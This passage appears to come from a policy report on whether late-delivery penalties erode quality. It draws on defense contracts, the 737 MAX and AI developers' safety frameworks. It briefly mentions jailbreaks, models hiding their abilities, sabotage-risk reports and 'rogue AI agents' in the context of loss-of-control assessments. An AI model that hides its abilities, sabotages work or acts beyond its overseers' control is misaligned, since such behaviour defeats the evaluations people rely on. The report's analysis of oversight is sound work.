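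Finally, counting papers gives weak results as much weight as strong ones. Some of the nine papers that found lower quality reported effects that could easily be due to chance, as did two of the three that found higher quality. The third relied on a correlation that did not account for other differences between projects. The evidence still favors some loss of quality, but it doesn't support a single figure for how much.

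Time pressure can even encourage honesty. In one experiment, people under time pressure were more willing to report bad news about a project, and in another they were less inclined to continue a failing one. These results fit the hope behind Austin's model that tight deadlines can discourage concealment, but neither experiment tested a fine for lateness.

### Pressure from a penalty

Pressure in these studies had many causes, including commercial competition and a culture of long hours, but Kuutila and colleagues found that the usual cause was poor estimates of how long work would take. A financial penalty might have a different effect because a company can choose to pay it, and managers may absorb the cost without passing the pressure on to the people doing the work.

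The student experiments on reviewing requirements and writing test cases come closer to a financial penalty, since they created pressure with a reward instead of a time limit. Neither found a significant loss of quality. The losses in manual testing and simple database queries came under fixed time limits. People may protect quality better when they can choose to give up a reward, but the tasks also differed, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

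### Shortened testing at OpenAI

*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), an Investing.com summary, says the Financial Times story about OpenAI's hurried testing relied on eight people familiar with the matter. City AM adds that some evaluators had less than a week for testing. The summaries all draw on the same newspaper story, so their agreement does not make it more certain. They describe cuts in testing time and effort but do not report how many dangers the testers missed.

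When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated safety framework. A former employee told the newsletter that details of safety procedures were "very siloed" and added, "I could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it". If that uncertainty was common, a penalty for breaking promises could not easily have influenced the people whose work determined whether the company kept them.

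### Which safety work resembles the tasks studied

Searching a model for known kinds of dangerous behavior is much like testing a program by hand. With less time, evaluators will probably try fewer approaches and find fewer problems, unless the developer adds people or computing power. Fatigue matters less when software runs the tests, but people still have to design them and interpret the results.

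Reviewing a risk assessment resembles code review and patent examination, and a reviewer with too little time may approve a weak argument. Documentation is also easy to neglect. In one survey covered by the review, software designers most often cited lack of time or money as their reason for not recording why they had made a decision. An AI developer that skipped such records might meet its deadline but leave later reviewers unable to check why it had ruled out a danger.

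Open research is much less like the work in these studies. A team trying to learn whether a model is hiding its abilities may not know if the answer will take two weeks or two years, so nobody can say whether a three-month deadline is generous or impossible. The database experiment suggests that some people cannot work faster just because they have less time. But its participants had short tasks with correct answers, while a safety researcher may not know what a correct answer would look like.

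## Late-delivery penalties in defense and aircraft contracts

Military ships and aircraft often arrive late and with known defects, but penalties for lateness do not seem to be the main reason. In the three US weapons programs described here, unfinished designs, missing parts and buyers who needed the equipment explain most of the delays and defects. Payment terms had a narrower effect, leading contractors to put work that earned money ahead of work that didn't. A contract for a passenger aircraft, the Boeing 737 MAX, created a more direct danger because Boeing would lose money if pilots needed more training.

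### How defense contracts put money on time

The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for most US government purchases, allows liquidated damages when the government needs delivery on time and its loss from a delay would be hard to calculate. It treats these damages as compensation, not punishment, much as the Supreme Court did in the egg case. Contractors do not owe them for delays beyond their control.

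The weapons contracts below rely more on other terms. GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (2013), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, describes three main types of contract:

- **Cost-reimbursement:** The government pays all allowable costs, including the cost of redoing bad work. The Navy often uses this type for the first ship of a new design.
- **Fixed-price-incentive:** The two sides agree on a target cost and a maximum price. They share any overrun up to the maximum, and the contractor generally pays for the rest.
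- **Firm-fixed-price:** The contractor receives an agreed price and pays for any overrun itself.

Delay is expensive under both types of fixed-price contract, even without a lateness clause, because the contractor must keep paying engineers and testers for the extra months.

Holding back payment until delivery works much like a late charge. Commercial ship buyers sometimes hold back 60 to 80 percent of the price. A shipbuilder waiting for $600 million and borrowing at 6 percent a year would pay about $3 million in interest for each month of delay. The Navy, by contrast, pays for most of a ship during construction. In one contract, it held back 5 percent of each payment during the first quarter of the work and only 1 percent during the last quarter.

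The government can also pay fees on top of the contractor's basic profit. It calculates an incentive fee by formula, such as a sum for each aircraft delivered on time. An award fee depends on officials' judgment of the contractor's performance.

### Navy ships with thousands of known defects

Navy inspectors test each new ship at sea before the Navy accepts it. They mark the most serious problems as starred deficiencies, which the builder must fix before delivery unless the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's senior officer, grants a waiver. The rules for other defects are looser. The fixed-price contracts that GAO reviewed in 2013 required builders to correct defects they were responsible for, but only as far as necessary to protect the ship's ability to operate. A Navy contracting officer decided which defects that appeared late in testing met that standard.

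A builder could therefore deliver an unfinished ship. In April 2009 the Navy accepted LHD 8, an amphibious assault ship, with more than 12,000 defects that the builder still had to correct. Inspectors had found almost 70 percent of them before or during the builder's sea trials, so the Navy knew about most of them well before accepting the ship. A month later the Navy accepted an aircraft carrier with about 7 percent of its compartments unfinished.

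Navy officials disagreed about what delivery meant. The office that wrote the policy told GAO that a ship should have no defects when the Navy accepts it, especially defects that the builder had to fix. Officials running the shipbuilding programs aimed to finish by the date when the fleet takes over full financial responsibility, which can be many months later. The policy partly supported them, because it also said that postponing work could be prudent for reasons of money or workload.

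Four years later, GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (2017) found that the policy still did not make clear which defects builders had to correct or by when. GAO followed six ships, together worth $6.3 billion, from delivery until the Navy handed them to the fleet. Serious construction defects fell from 363 to 45, but 54 required system certifications were still incomplete at the end. One ship, LCS 4, reached the fleet with a radar fault that could have caused it to launch countermeasures unintentionally. The Navy took nearly four more months to correct the fault.

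The Navy sometimes changed a contract instead of enforcing it. GAO describes work that the Navy removed from a shipbuilding contract to reduce cost and delay before delivery, then bought under a separate contract afterward. The ship could then be delivered closer to its official date, even though it was no closer to being finished. An AI developer could do something similar by publishing a risk assessment on the due date and leaving the hardest questions for a later supplement, if the rules let it decide what a complete assessment contains.

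### Why the Navy accepted them

GAO found that the Navy had put its own schedule first, so a late charge is not a convincing explanation for these defects. LHD 8 was already more than a year and a half late after Hurricane Katrina, a strike and trouble with the ship's control system. Officials wanted the unfinished carrier for training missions. In a third case, inspectors recommended against accepting a missile-tracking ship, T-AGM 25, because almost none of its major systems were in satisfactory condition. The Navy held a second trial and then accepted the ship with more than 600 items for the builder to correct, partly because it needed to install equipment at another location.

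The Navy also had few other shipbuilders to choose from. Two companies owned all but three of the larger shipyards that built its ships, and only one yard could build aircraft carriers. A buyer in that position cannot easily reject a ship and switch to another builder, and it has an interest in keeping its current builder solvent.

Once the Navy had accepted a ship, the builder had little money at stake. The Navy normally kept a reserve of 0.75 to 1.5 percent of the contract's value at delivery, or $7.5 million to $15 million on a $1 billion ship, and could withhold more for unfinished work. For LHD 8, it kept about 2.5 percent of the estimated final cost, and some of the work was still going on years later. GAO found in 2016 that the Navy paid to correct the vast majority of builders' defects found after delivery. A builder that expects this has less reason to look hard for faults before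 delivery.

Withholding more money could help. The Navy held back over $15 million in payments on four unfinished amphibious ships until their builder fixed a persistent problem with dirty pipes, and officials told GAO that this worked. The penalty was for poor work, so the builder could not have avoided it by finishing sooner.

In 2009 the Navy began a campaign to improve quality, focused particularly on starred deficiencies, the most serious kind. Both starred and total defects generally fell, but the starred count did not reliably indicate how many other defects a ship had. The destroyers DDG 110 and DDG 111 each arrived with no starred deficiencies that the builder had to fix, but DDG 110 had 194 less serious ones and DDG 111 had 3,281. A regulator that counted only the most serious gaps in safety assessments could similarly miss large differences in how carefully they were done.

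Even a full list of defects may not reveal the underlying problem. During construction of another destroyer, inspectors found bad welds on the mast, and the builder corrected them. In 2011, welds on a different part of the mast failed during a training exercise, and only the cables kept that section from falling. Navy investigators blamed the builder's poor workmanship and weak quality checks.

The people who know the most about a ship's condition may have little say in whether the Navy accepts it. In 2022 GAO found that the Navy's approval process left out reports from its own supervisors at the shipyards.

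### Commercial ships with large late charges

Commercial shipbuilders face much stronger financial pressure to deliver on time than Navy shipbuilders do. According to GAO, a late drill ship can cost its owner more than $600,000 a day in lost revenue, and its builder can owe tens of millions of dollars in liquidated damages. Yet most of the commercial ships GAO examined arrived in better condition than the Navy's, which suggests that such charges don't usually lead to corner cutting.

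The table compares ships delivered in 2012 and 2013. The Navy figures include only defects that the builder was responsible for correcting.

| Ship | Type | Uncorrected defects at delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Ensco DS 6 | Commercial drill ship | 4 |
| West Auriga | Commercial drill ship | 50 |
| Noble Don Taylor | Commercial drill ship | 59 |
| Celebrity Reflection | Cruise ship | 700, mostly minor |
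| T-AKE 14 | Navy cargo ship | 0 |
| DDG 112 | Navy destroyer | 602 |
| LCS 3 | Navy littoral combat ship | 949 |
| LPD 24 | Navy amphibious transport | 1,136 |

Commercial builders made many mistakes too. The buyer and builder of the Noble Don Taylor recorded more than 15,000 items for correction during construction, and about 3,800 remained just before sea trials. The builder then fixed nearly all of these, because commercial buyers refuse ships with problems that affect safety or operation and often withhold a large share of the price until they are satisfied. Their inspectors also patrol the yard during construction, some for more than half their time.

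This is the best evidence in the defense reports that a large late-delivery penalty can coexist with good quality. It does not show that such penalties improve quality, because the commercial buyers also had more builders to choose from, bought different kinds of ships and defined defects differently, and GAO chose leading companies in their industries. But it is consistent with Holmstrom and Milgrom's point about monitoring quality in factories.

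Contract type alone explains less. The Navy moved its T-AKE cargo ships from fixed-price-incentive to firm-fixed-price contracts starting with the tenth ship, and the last ship arrived with no defects for the builder to correct. However, the three ships before the change had only four, eight and five such defects, so most of the improvement came earlier. GAO attributes the improvement partly to the builder's growing experience and its partnership with a leading foreign shipyard. T-AGM 25, which inspectors had recommended against accepting, also had a firm-fixed-price contract.

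### The KC-46 tanker

In 2011 Boeing won a fixed-price-incentive contract to develop the KC-46, an Air Force aerial refueling plane based on the 767 passenger jet, and agreed to deliver the first 18 aircraft by August 2017. According to GAO's *KC-46 Tanker Modernization* (2019), the Air Force would pay 60 percent of any overrun and Boeing 40 percent until the price of the development work reached a ceiling of $4.9 billion. Boeing would pay for everything above that.

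By February 2019 Boeing expected development to cost about $6.2 billion, which was $1.3 billion over the ceiling, and it had to pay the excess itself. It had delivered the first aircraft that January, almost three years late. An inaccurate wiring design, faulty fuel system parts and slow safety certification all added to the delay, and Boeing had to keep more engineers and testers than it had planned.

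The Air Force knew about three critical defects when it accepted that aircraft. Operators watch a screen to guide the refueling boom, a rigid tube that carries fuel to the other plane. In some light they could not see well enough to guide it safely, and sometimes the boom struck the other plane without their noticing. The boom was also too stiff for lighter aircraft. GAO warned that a strike could damage the coating that hides stealth aircraft from radar.

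Officials negotiated minimum specifications and accepted the planes conditionally, which gave the Air Force extra capability and let it begin operational testing. The Air Force withheld 20 percent of the price of each plane until Boeing corrected the critical defects and met all the contract's specifications. The first 52 production aircraft cost about $7.8 billion, or $150 million each, so the Air Force withheld roughly $30 million per plane.

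#### Defects the contract did not cover

The contract required the vision system to provide a clear picture in all lighting conditions, so Boeing had to redesign it and refit every aircraft at its own expense. But the development contract did not specify how much force it should take to compress the boom, and the Air Force had later accepted Boeing's proposed figure. The government therefore had to pay to correct the boom, at an estimated cost of more than $300 million.

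Both faults made refueling more dangerous, but only one broke the contract. Similarly, a penalty for breaking a safety commitment cannot apply to dangers that nobody thought to include in the commitment.

#### How payment directed the work

The KC-46 tanker is better evidence that financial incentives can distort where a company puts its effort than that they lead it to do poor work deliberately. Boeing had begun building production aircraft with its own money and became eligible for further payment when the Air Force accepted them. Officials told GAO that, once Boeing had the production contracts, it gave priority to finishing those aircraft and to the tests it needed to begin deliveries. The officials would have preferred more work on certifying that the tanker could refuel particular types of aircraft. The Air Force needed those certifications for operational testing, which the government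 led and paid for.

This is close to what the multitask model predicts, although the account comes from the customer's officials and GAO does not measure how long the certifications were delayed. Other Air Force units added to the delay by hesitating to lend aircraft for the tests, because they feared the boom would damage the planes.

Boeing's earlier payments had depended on its spending instead of its results. It could claim up to 80 percent of its costs as it incurred them. By November 2015 it had received 80 percent of the permitted payments for the four test aircraft but had completed only 15 percent of the flight tests.

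Making Boeing pay for defects may also have made the Air Force less careful. The original plan called for Boeing to finish 66 percent of flight testing before the decision to begin production. Boeing had finished about a third when officials approved production in August 2016, and they awarded the first two production contracts within a week. One reason they gave for going ahead was that Boeing would have to pay to correct any defects found in later tests. But crews would still have to fly with those defects until they were fixed.

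#### Whether withholding money produced a repair

The 20 percent gave the Air Force some leverage but did not produce a quick repair. In 2019 officials expected a redesigned vision system in three or four years. By January 2022 the tanker had seven critical deficiencies, and the decision to begin full production had slipped by nearly four years, according to Military Times' *US Air Force could repeat KC-46 vision system mistake, warns watchdog* (2022). GAO warned that month that the Air Force planned to commit to the new vision system before all its technology was ready.

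The redesign was still causing delays when GAO reviewed the tanker fleet again in 2026. Air & Space Forces Magazine's article on the review, *GAO: Tanker Fleet Struggling with Readiness*, reports that 62 percent of KC-46s were fit for missions in fiscal 2024, compared with just under 68 percent of KC-135s, the Eisenhower-era tankers they are replacing.

Boeing might have taken even longer if no money had been withheld. But a larger penalty does not give a contractor a solution it doesn't yet know how to reach.

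The fixed price could have led Boeing to choose a cheaper design, but GAO does not identify any such decision. It attributes the overruns and delays to technical and certification problems on a project that the Air Force had considered relatively low-risk. In early 2019 the Air Force also halted deliveries twice after tools and other debris turned up inside aircraft. The debris could be a sign of hurried work, although GAO does not link it to the schedule.

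### The F-35 and fees for late aircraft

Lockheed Martin and Pratt & Whitney both had contracts that tied money to on-time delivery. In 2024, Lockheed Martin delivered all 110 of its F-35 fighter jets late, by an average of 238 days, up from 61 the year before, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025). Pratt & Whitney also delivered all 123 of its engines late, by an average of 155 days.

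For jets delivered between 2021 and 2024, Lockheed could earn part of an on-time fee even if an aircraft was up to 60 days late, though the fee fell with each late day. The actual amounts are confidential, but suppose the full fee was $600,000 and fell evenly to zero over the 60 days. Each late day would cost Lockheed $10,000, so a jet 30 days late would still earn $300,000. After day 60, the fee would give the company no reason to deliver a jet 200 days late rather than 238. Capped damages in building contracts also stop discouraging delay once the cap is reached.

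The next contract also included an on-time fee, but officials realized that Lockheed would miss nearly all of it. The program changed the contract so that the company could earn some of the money in other ways. It redirected over $100 million to software laboratories and a similar amount to repairs, hardware and test equipment. Officials believed these would address some of the causes of delay, and spending the money this way may have been better than keeping it. But GAO points out that keeping it would have saved taxpayers millions, and that the change gave Lockheed a second chance at fees it would otherwise have lost. A contractor that expects such a change has less reason to fear missing the original date.

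A late-delivery penalty in Pratt & Whitney's contract reduced its fees by more than $10 million across three batches of engines. The company still earned tens of millions of dollars for passing quality tests and keeping assembly time down. GAO concluded that the penalty had not improved punctuality. One likely reason is that late parts from suppliers were delaying the start of production by four months, while the fee for assembly time rewarded speed only after work had begun.

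#### Jets without combat software

The main cause of the late jets was a $1.9 billion package of new hardware and software called Technology Refresh 3. A key processor went into production with an immature design, and the software was unstable. At first the military refused to accept jets without a working package, and Lockheed parked them at its facilities. By July 2024 officials feared that more than 100 jets could end up parked there, and that a single accident or attack might damage many of them.

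The F-35 program then began accepting jets that could not be used in combat. It withheld about $5 million for each one and agreed to release parts of it as Lockheed met criteria such as showing that the weapons worked. By May 2025 the program had accepted 174 of these jets, so the total withheld would have been about $870 million. The armed forces used the jets for training while they waited for better software. But the government had already paid most of the price, and each unfinished jet counted as a delivery.

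The jets have had other shortfalls besides missing combat software. Since 2018, Lockheed has delivered them with an average of about 40 major departures each from the contract's specifications. By March 2025 the company had requested 830 different departures over the life of the program, and 475 of those requests were still open, some after 15 years. The government can close a request by accepting the fault in exchange for a concession such as a lower price. Officials told GAO that most of the open requests were low-risk but could not produce data to support this.

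Late penalties are hard to blame for these faults, because the penalties were weak and every aircraft was late anyway. The program chose to develop and build the F-35 at the same time, and it kept ordering more jets than Lockheed and its suppliers could deliver. The F-35 is better evidence that small or negotiable penalties don't get aircraft delivered on time than that serious penalties reduce quality.

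### Award fees without results

The F-35 fees continue an old pattern. In 2005 GAO reported that the Department of Defense had paid billions of dollars in award and incentive fees regardless of how its programs turned out. In 2009 GAO found that new guidance had improved practice but that agencies applied it inconsistently. In 2017 it still called for better information on what the incentives achieved, according to the list of earlier work in its F-35 report.

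Award fees can in principle reward careful work that a formula would miss, because officials can judge the contractor's whole performance. But those officials work closely with the contractor and may share responsibility for the program's results. If they pay most of the fee every time, the contractor has little reason to change. An AI regulator that could reduce fines for good-faith effort would likewise need to avoid granting large reductions routinely.

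The department's poor information also makes it hard to tell how late penalties affect quality across many contracts. The best test would compare similar weapons with different late charges and track their defects for several years after delivery. GAO's 2013 review of 11 shipbuilding programs comes closest among these reports, but it compares contract types and payment terms, not late charges. Officials also choose firmer prices for designs they already understand, so even in a larger review, better results under those contracts could be due to easier projects rather than the contract terms.

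### The 737 MAX and the price of a training requirement

Boeing's contract with Southwest Airlines gave Boeing a different incentive, to avoid a simulator training requirement for the 737 MAX. According to a 2020 report by the U.S. House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing had promised Southwest about $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed that training. Southwest's pilots already flew earlier 737s, and an airline saves time and money if its pilots can switch to a new aircraft after a short computer course.

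Whether Boeing had to pay depended on what training regulators concluded pilots needed, not on when Boeing finished its safety work. The regulators relied partly on information from Boeing to reach that conclusion. On an order of 200 aircraft, a requirement for simulator training would have cost the company about $200 million.

Suppose a careful study had a 40 percent chance of showing that pilots needed simulator training, while a superficial one had a 10 percent chance. For the same order, choosing the careful study would raise Boeing's expected payment by $60 million, not counting the cost of the study. Allowing more time would not remove this incentive, as it could if the penalty were for missing a deadline. Boeing would still save money by not studying whether pilots needed the training, or by describing a new feature in a way that made the training seem unnecessary.

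The MAX had such a feature, flight-control software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. MCAS played a part in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. The House committee accused Boeing of withholding crucial information about the software from regulators, airlines and pilots. In January 2020, Boeing itself recommended simulator training for MAX pilots.

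Boeing probably had reasons for its conduct besides the Southwest clause. Other airlines also wanted to avoid extra training, and Boeing was competing with a new version of the Airbus A320, so a simulator requirement would have made the MAX less attractive to buyers even without the clause. The faults in MCAS also came from design decisions that the clause did not require, such as relying on one sensor. But the clause turned a general commercial concern into a definite sum that managers could weigh against a safety finding.

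Southwest wanted the clause because extra training would have cost it money. AI customers might make similar requests. A hospital, for example, could ask for a refund if safety testing forced a developer to remove a promised feature, which would give the developer a financial reason not to test that feature thoroughly. If-then commitments create a similar incentive even without such a clause, and a fine for releasing a model too soon would not remove the temptation to avoid finding a dangerous capability.

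## How AI developers responded when safety promises became binding

AI developers have carried out some demanding safety promises and rewritten others. At Anthropic, the prospect of holding back a model led staff to build better protection against misuse, but it also put pressure on the company's judgments about danger. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. After California introduced fines for developers that break their own safety frameworks, Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a separate document to satisfy the law and kept their older policies voluntary.

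### Anthropic's promise to pause

From September 2023 to February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy consisted mainly of if-then commitments. If a model gained a dangerous ability, such as helping someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon, the company was supposed to hold it back or pause development until the required safeguards were ready. No law or contract enforced these commitments. Anthropic might have had to give up months of sales to avoid the damage to its reputation from breaking them.

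In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had fallen short of the policy in other ways besides finishing a round of evaluations three days late. It had replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy with ones it considered better. Some evaluations omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. In one area, the tests could not establish the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that these lapses created minimal risk.

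A team under a deadline might cut corners by leaving out those techniques, although Anthropic did not blame the deadline for the omission. Outsiders would have had trouble discovering it. If each lapse could have led to a fine, the company would have had a reason to keep quiet about this one.

### Karnofsky's account of what the policy did

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy. When the new version came out in February 2026, he published a long account of how the old one had worked.

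He considers resistance to jailbreaks its clearest success. A jailbreak is a trick for getting a model to give help it is supposed to refuse. Researchers prioritized classifiers, separate AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers, largely because the policy called for strong protection against people seeking help with chemical and biological weapons. The classifiers then had to run inside Anthropic's products without costing too much or blocking too many harmless questions. Staff also had to decide which customers could have exemptions and ensure that partner companies offering the models used the same protections.

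Those jobs belonged to departments with other priorities. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have reached the same standard without something like the policy, because everyone knew the company's leaders had publicly committed to the goal. He is unsure whether the result justified the effort.

The effect on security was more mixed. Anthropic built up its security work faster, which Karnofsky thinks was good. But staff concentrated on a handful of measures, especially limits on how quickly data can leave the company's systems, which make model weights harder to steal. He considers the limits a reasonable bet but worries that the company neglected many small, routine improvements. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this imbalance when only part of a job is rewarded. Karnofsky gives no figures for how much was neglected, but Anthropic's main security goal is now to complete a long list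 of such improvements.

The next set of safeguards caused more trouble. Staff generally understood the policy to mean that models with more dangerous abilities would need protection from state-backed thieves. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching those abilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to be ready in time except to pause development, perhaps for years, or restrict the company's work so much that the effect would be similar. Staff could gamble on long-shot projects or make ordinary improvements and hope the requirement would not apply soon, and they no longer had the urgency that had helped with jailbreaks.

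Finding that a model had crossed one of those thresholds would also have severely damaged the company. This is the pressure to declare models incapable that Karnofsky described. Boeing's training clause had a similar effect because it made the money depend on what a safety study found.

The evidence about danger left plenty of room for judgment. Anthropic activated its stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomized trial and other work, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. When the evidence is this unclear, staff can reach the conclusion that costs their company less without lying.

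On February 10, 2026, in the policy's last weeks, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It conceded that this was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessment was "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, because it had already promised one for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. The disputed judgment mattered less because the company did this extra work whether or not a model had crossed the threshold.

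Karnofsky concludes that public targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable. He compares this to running five kilometers, where aiming for a personal record produces a faster time than aiming for a world record. He also warns that people who find a requirement unreasonable will satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose. If he is right, a fine for missing an unreachable target would produce little extra safety work and make it more expensive for a company to conclude honestly that it had missed the target.

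Karnofsky had pushed for the new version for about a year and takes significant responsibility for it, so his description of the old policy's harms also defends his own work. Some of what he reports is awkward for Anthropic, though, including the pressure on its assessments. His account is good evidence that this pressure existed, but it shows little about how much damage the pressure did, because he does not identify any assessment that came out wrong.

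### The security footnote of May 2025

Anthropic narrowed its security standard shortly before the standard first applied. The old wording excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the list of thieves the safeguards had to stop. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. It called this a minor revision and activated the safeguards later that month.

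The change made the standard easier to meet. Anthropic might have failed the old standard if a skilled employee with legitimate access to the weights could have stolen them, but it could still pass the new one. Karnofsky offers a more innocent explanation, saying that staff had disagreed about whether the standard covered such employees and that stopping them would have been unrealistic in the time available. Anthropic may therefore have been clearing up a real confusion, but it did so in its own favor when the alternative could have been a delayed release.

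### Version 3 and the Frontier Safety Roadmap

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic still lists the safeguards it thinks the whole industry should adopt, but it no longer promises to adopt all of them alone. It publishes regular Risk Reports on its models and sets itself goals with target dates in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. GovAI's analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, reports that the company calls the goals "ambitious but achievable" and accepts that falling short would "reflect poorly". Karnofsky expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and performance reviews to motivate staff, though he admits these are a weaker incentive than the threat of a pause.

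For many goals, Anthropic also states how confident it is of success. The table tracks the goals Anthropic had finished or retired by late October 2026, according to its archive.

| Goal | Original date | Stated confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customer data | April 1, 2026 | High | Finished March 29 |
| Choose and begin long-term security projects | April 1, 2026 | High | Recorded as done on April 2 |
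| Plan for an extremely secure research environment | May 15, 2026 | None given | Moved to September 30, then "broadly achieved" |
| Policy proposals for governments | July 1, 2026 | None given | Recorded as done on July 8 |
| Prototype for checking which model produced an output | September 30, 2026 | None given | Achieved |
| Check training and behavior against Claude's constitution | October 1, 2026 | High for some parts, moderate for others | Partly done, then retired on October 19 |
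| Automated search for jailbreaks | January 1, 2027 | Moderate | Finished October 6 |

The jailbreak goal is the most convincing success, because Anthropic had said in advance how it would judge the result. The automated system had to find more substantial weaknesses than the company's bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for successful jailbreaks. Anthropic compared the two on eight questions for each of three generations of classifiers, and the system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took a day or two, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

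Anthropic came closest to missing its goal for Claude's constitution, which describes the values and behavior it wants its models to have. It had promised to test its own safety arguments thoroughly, and it admits that it did less of this than it intended. It also stopped routinely checking a sample of its training data against the constitution, because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. In July it had already relaxed another part of the goal. The 90-day deadline for updating the public constitution would now start when Anthropic released a model trained on the new text, instead of when it changed the text internally.

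Anthropic retired the goal 18 days after it was due, and outsiders have only the company's word that its staff had more important work. A daily fine would have given Anthropic a reason to keep running a check it considered useless and to describe its testing as thorough, since nobody had defined "thorough". But the fine might also have led the company to run the missing tests.

### Whether a revisable promise counts as a promise

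Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that Anthropic now has "almost no meaningful commitments at all" on releasing models. He objects that the company promises to make a good argument that a release is safe, then decides for itself whether the argument is good. Gallagher points out that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that developers would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not keep unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

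Karnofsky replies that Anthropic cannot revise the policy whenever it likes, since this revision took a year of effort. That is a fair point about the full rewrite, but the May 2025 footnote shows that Anthropic could make a smaller change days before it mattered. The critics are right that the Roadmap is little evidence of how a company would behave under a penalty, because if Anthropic can move or retire a goal that has become a burden, its record mostly consists of goals it still wanted to meet.

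The evidence that the Risk Reports worked is stronger. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the August 2026 edition, Zvi Mowshowitz says he was wrong to be skeptical of them, because Anthropic revealed alarming information that it did not have to disclose. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is, one example was an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers that it had not previously noticed. Karnofsky had predicted that honesty would be easier once a bad finding no longer triggered drastic consequences. The disclosure fits his prediction, although nobody knows what Anthropic would have published under the old policy.

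### The AI research threshold

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had reached one of its most serious thresholds, at which AI doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. In its August Risk Report, the company had judged that it was below that threshold, though according to SiliconANGLE it said at the time that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before.

METR reviewed the relevant part of Anthropic's August report with access to confidential data. It agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but it thought those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. METR had made a related criticism of the February report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, objecting that Anthropic's argument did not account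 for how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely.

Five days after the November review, Anthropic amended its stock-market filing to say that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). An earlier amendment had said only that it might do so imminently. The day before the new filing, the company had written that its newest released model had probably not met the threshold by itself. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going.

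Under Anthropic's old policy, a dramatic acceleration of AI research would have called for the protections that Karnofsky thought impossible without a long pause. Under the new policy, according to GovAI, the company commits to pursue the relevant goals in its Roadmap. So when Anthropic declared the threshold met, doing so had much lighter consequences than before, and the company did not wait for a released model to cross the threshold. One would expect this if heavy consequences discourage honest findings.

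Other explanations are at least as plausible. AI really was speeding up the company's research, an outside reviewer had just questioned its judgment, and a company selling shares can be sued if it misleads investors about a known risk. Such lawsuits also impose a financial penalty, but for a false statement rather than a dangerous result.

Outside review also had limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers can see METR's main conclusions but cannot check much of the reasoning.

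### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

California's SB 53 made it possible to fine a developer for breaking its own safety framework, and the Midas Project has tried to hold OpenAI to that rule. It first accused OpenAI in February 2026, over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, required extra safeguards for a model with this rating, to guard against it pursuing aims of its own.

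OpenAI answered that it needed those safeguards only if a model could also operate independently for long periods, and that it believed this model could not. According to Fortune (2026), the company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". Gallagher reports that two outside analysts found the wording clear, and that OpenAI admits it has no robust way to test for that kind of independence. A developer in that position can both interpret its own promise and judge the evidence.

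The second accusation came in September. OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework in May and designated it as its framework under SB 53. The document covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI systems, and it sorts models into risk tiers. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any category. OpenAI is also accused of not publishing an assessment for loss of control, which Forlini calls striking given recent incidents involving rogue AI agents.

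OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the new models under its Preparedness Framework and given Astra the highest rating for cyber risk. But the Midas Project says that framework includes no assessment for loss of control.

The text supports part of the accusation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the company estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and that it publishes details of its assessments when a model launches. A launch announcement that doesn't mention loss of control appears inconsistent with that commitment. But OpenAI does not expressly promise to publish a tier for each model. It says it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it has not defined any for harmful manipulation. A court could find that OpenAI broke its framework by leaving out the assessment, but that it was never obliged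 to publish a tier.

### What the attorney general has done

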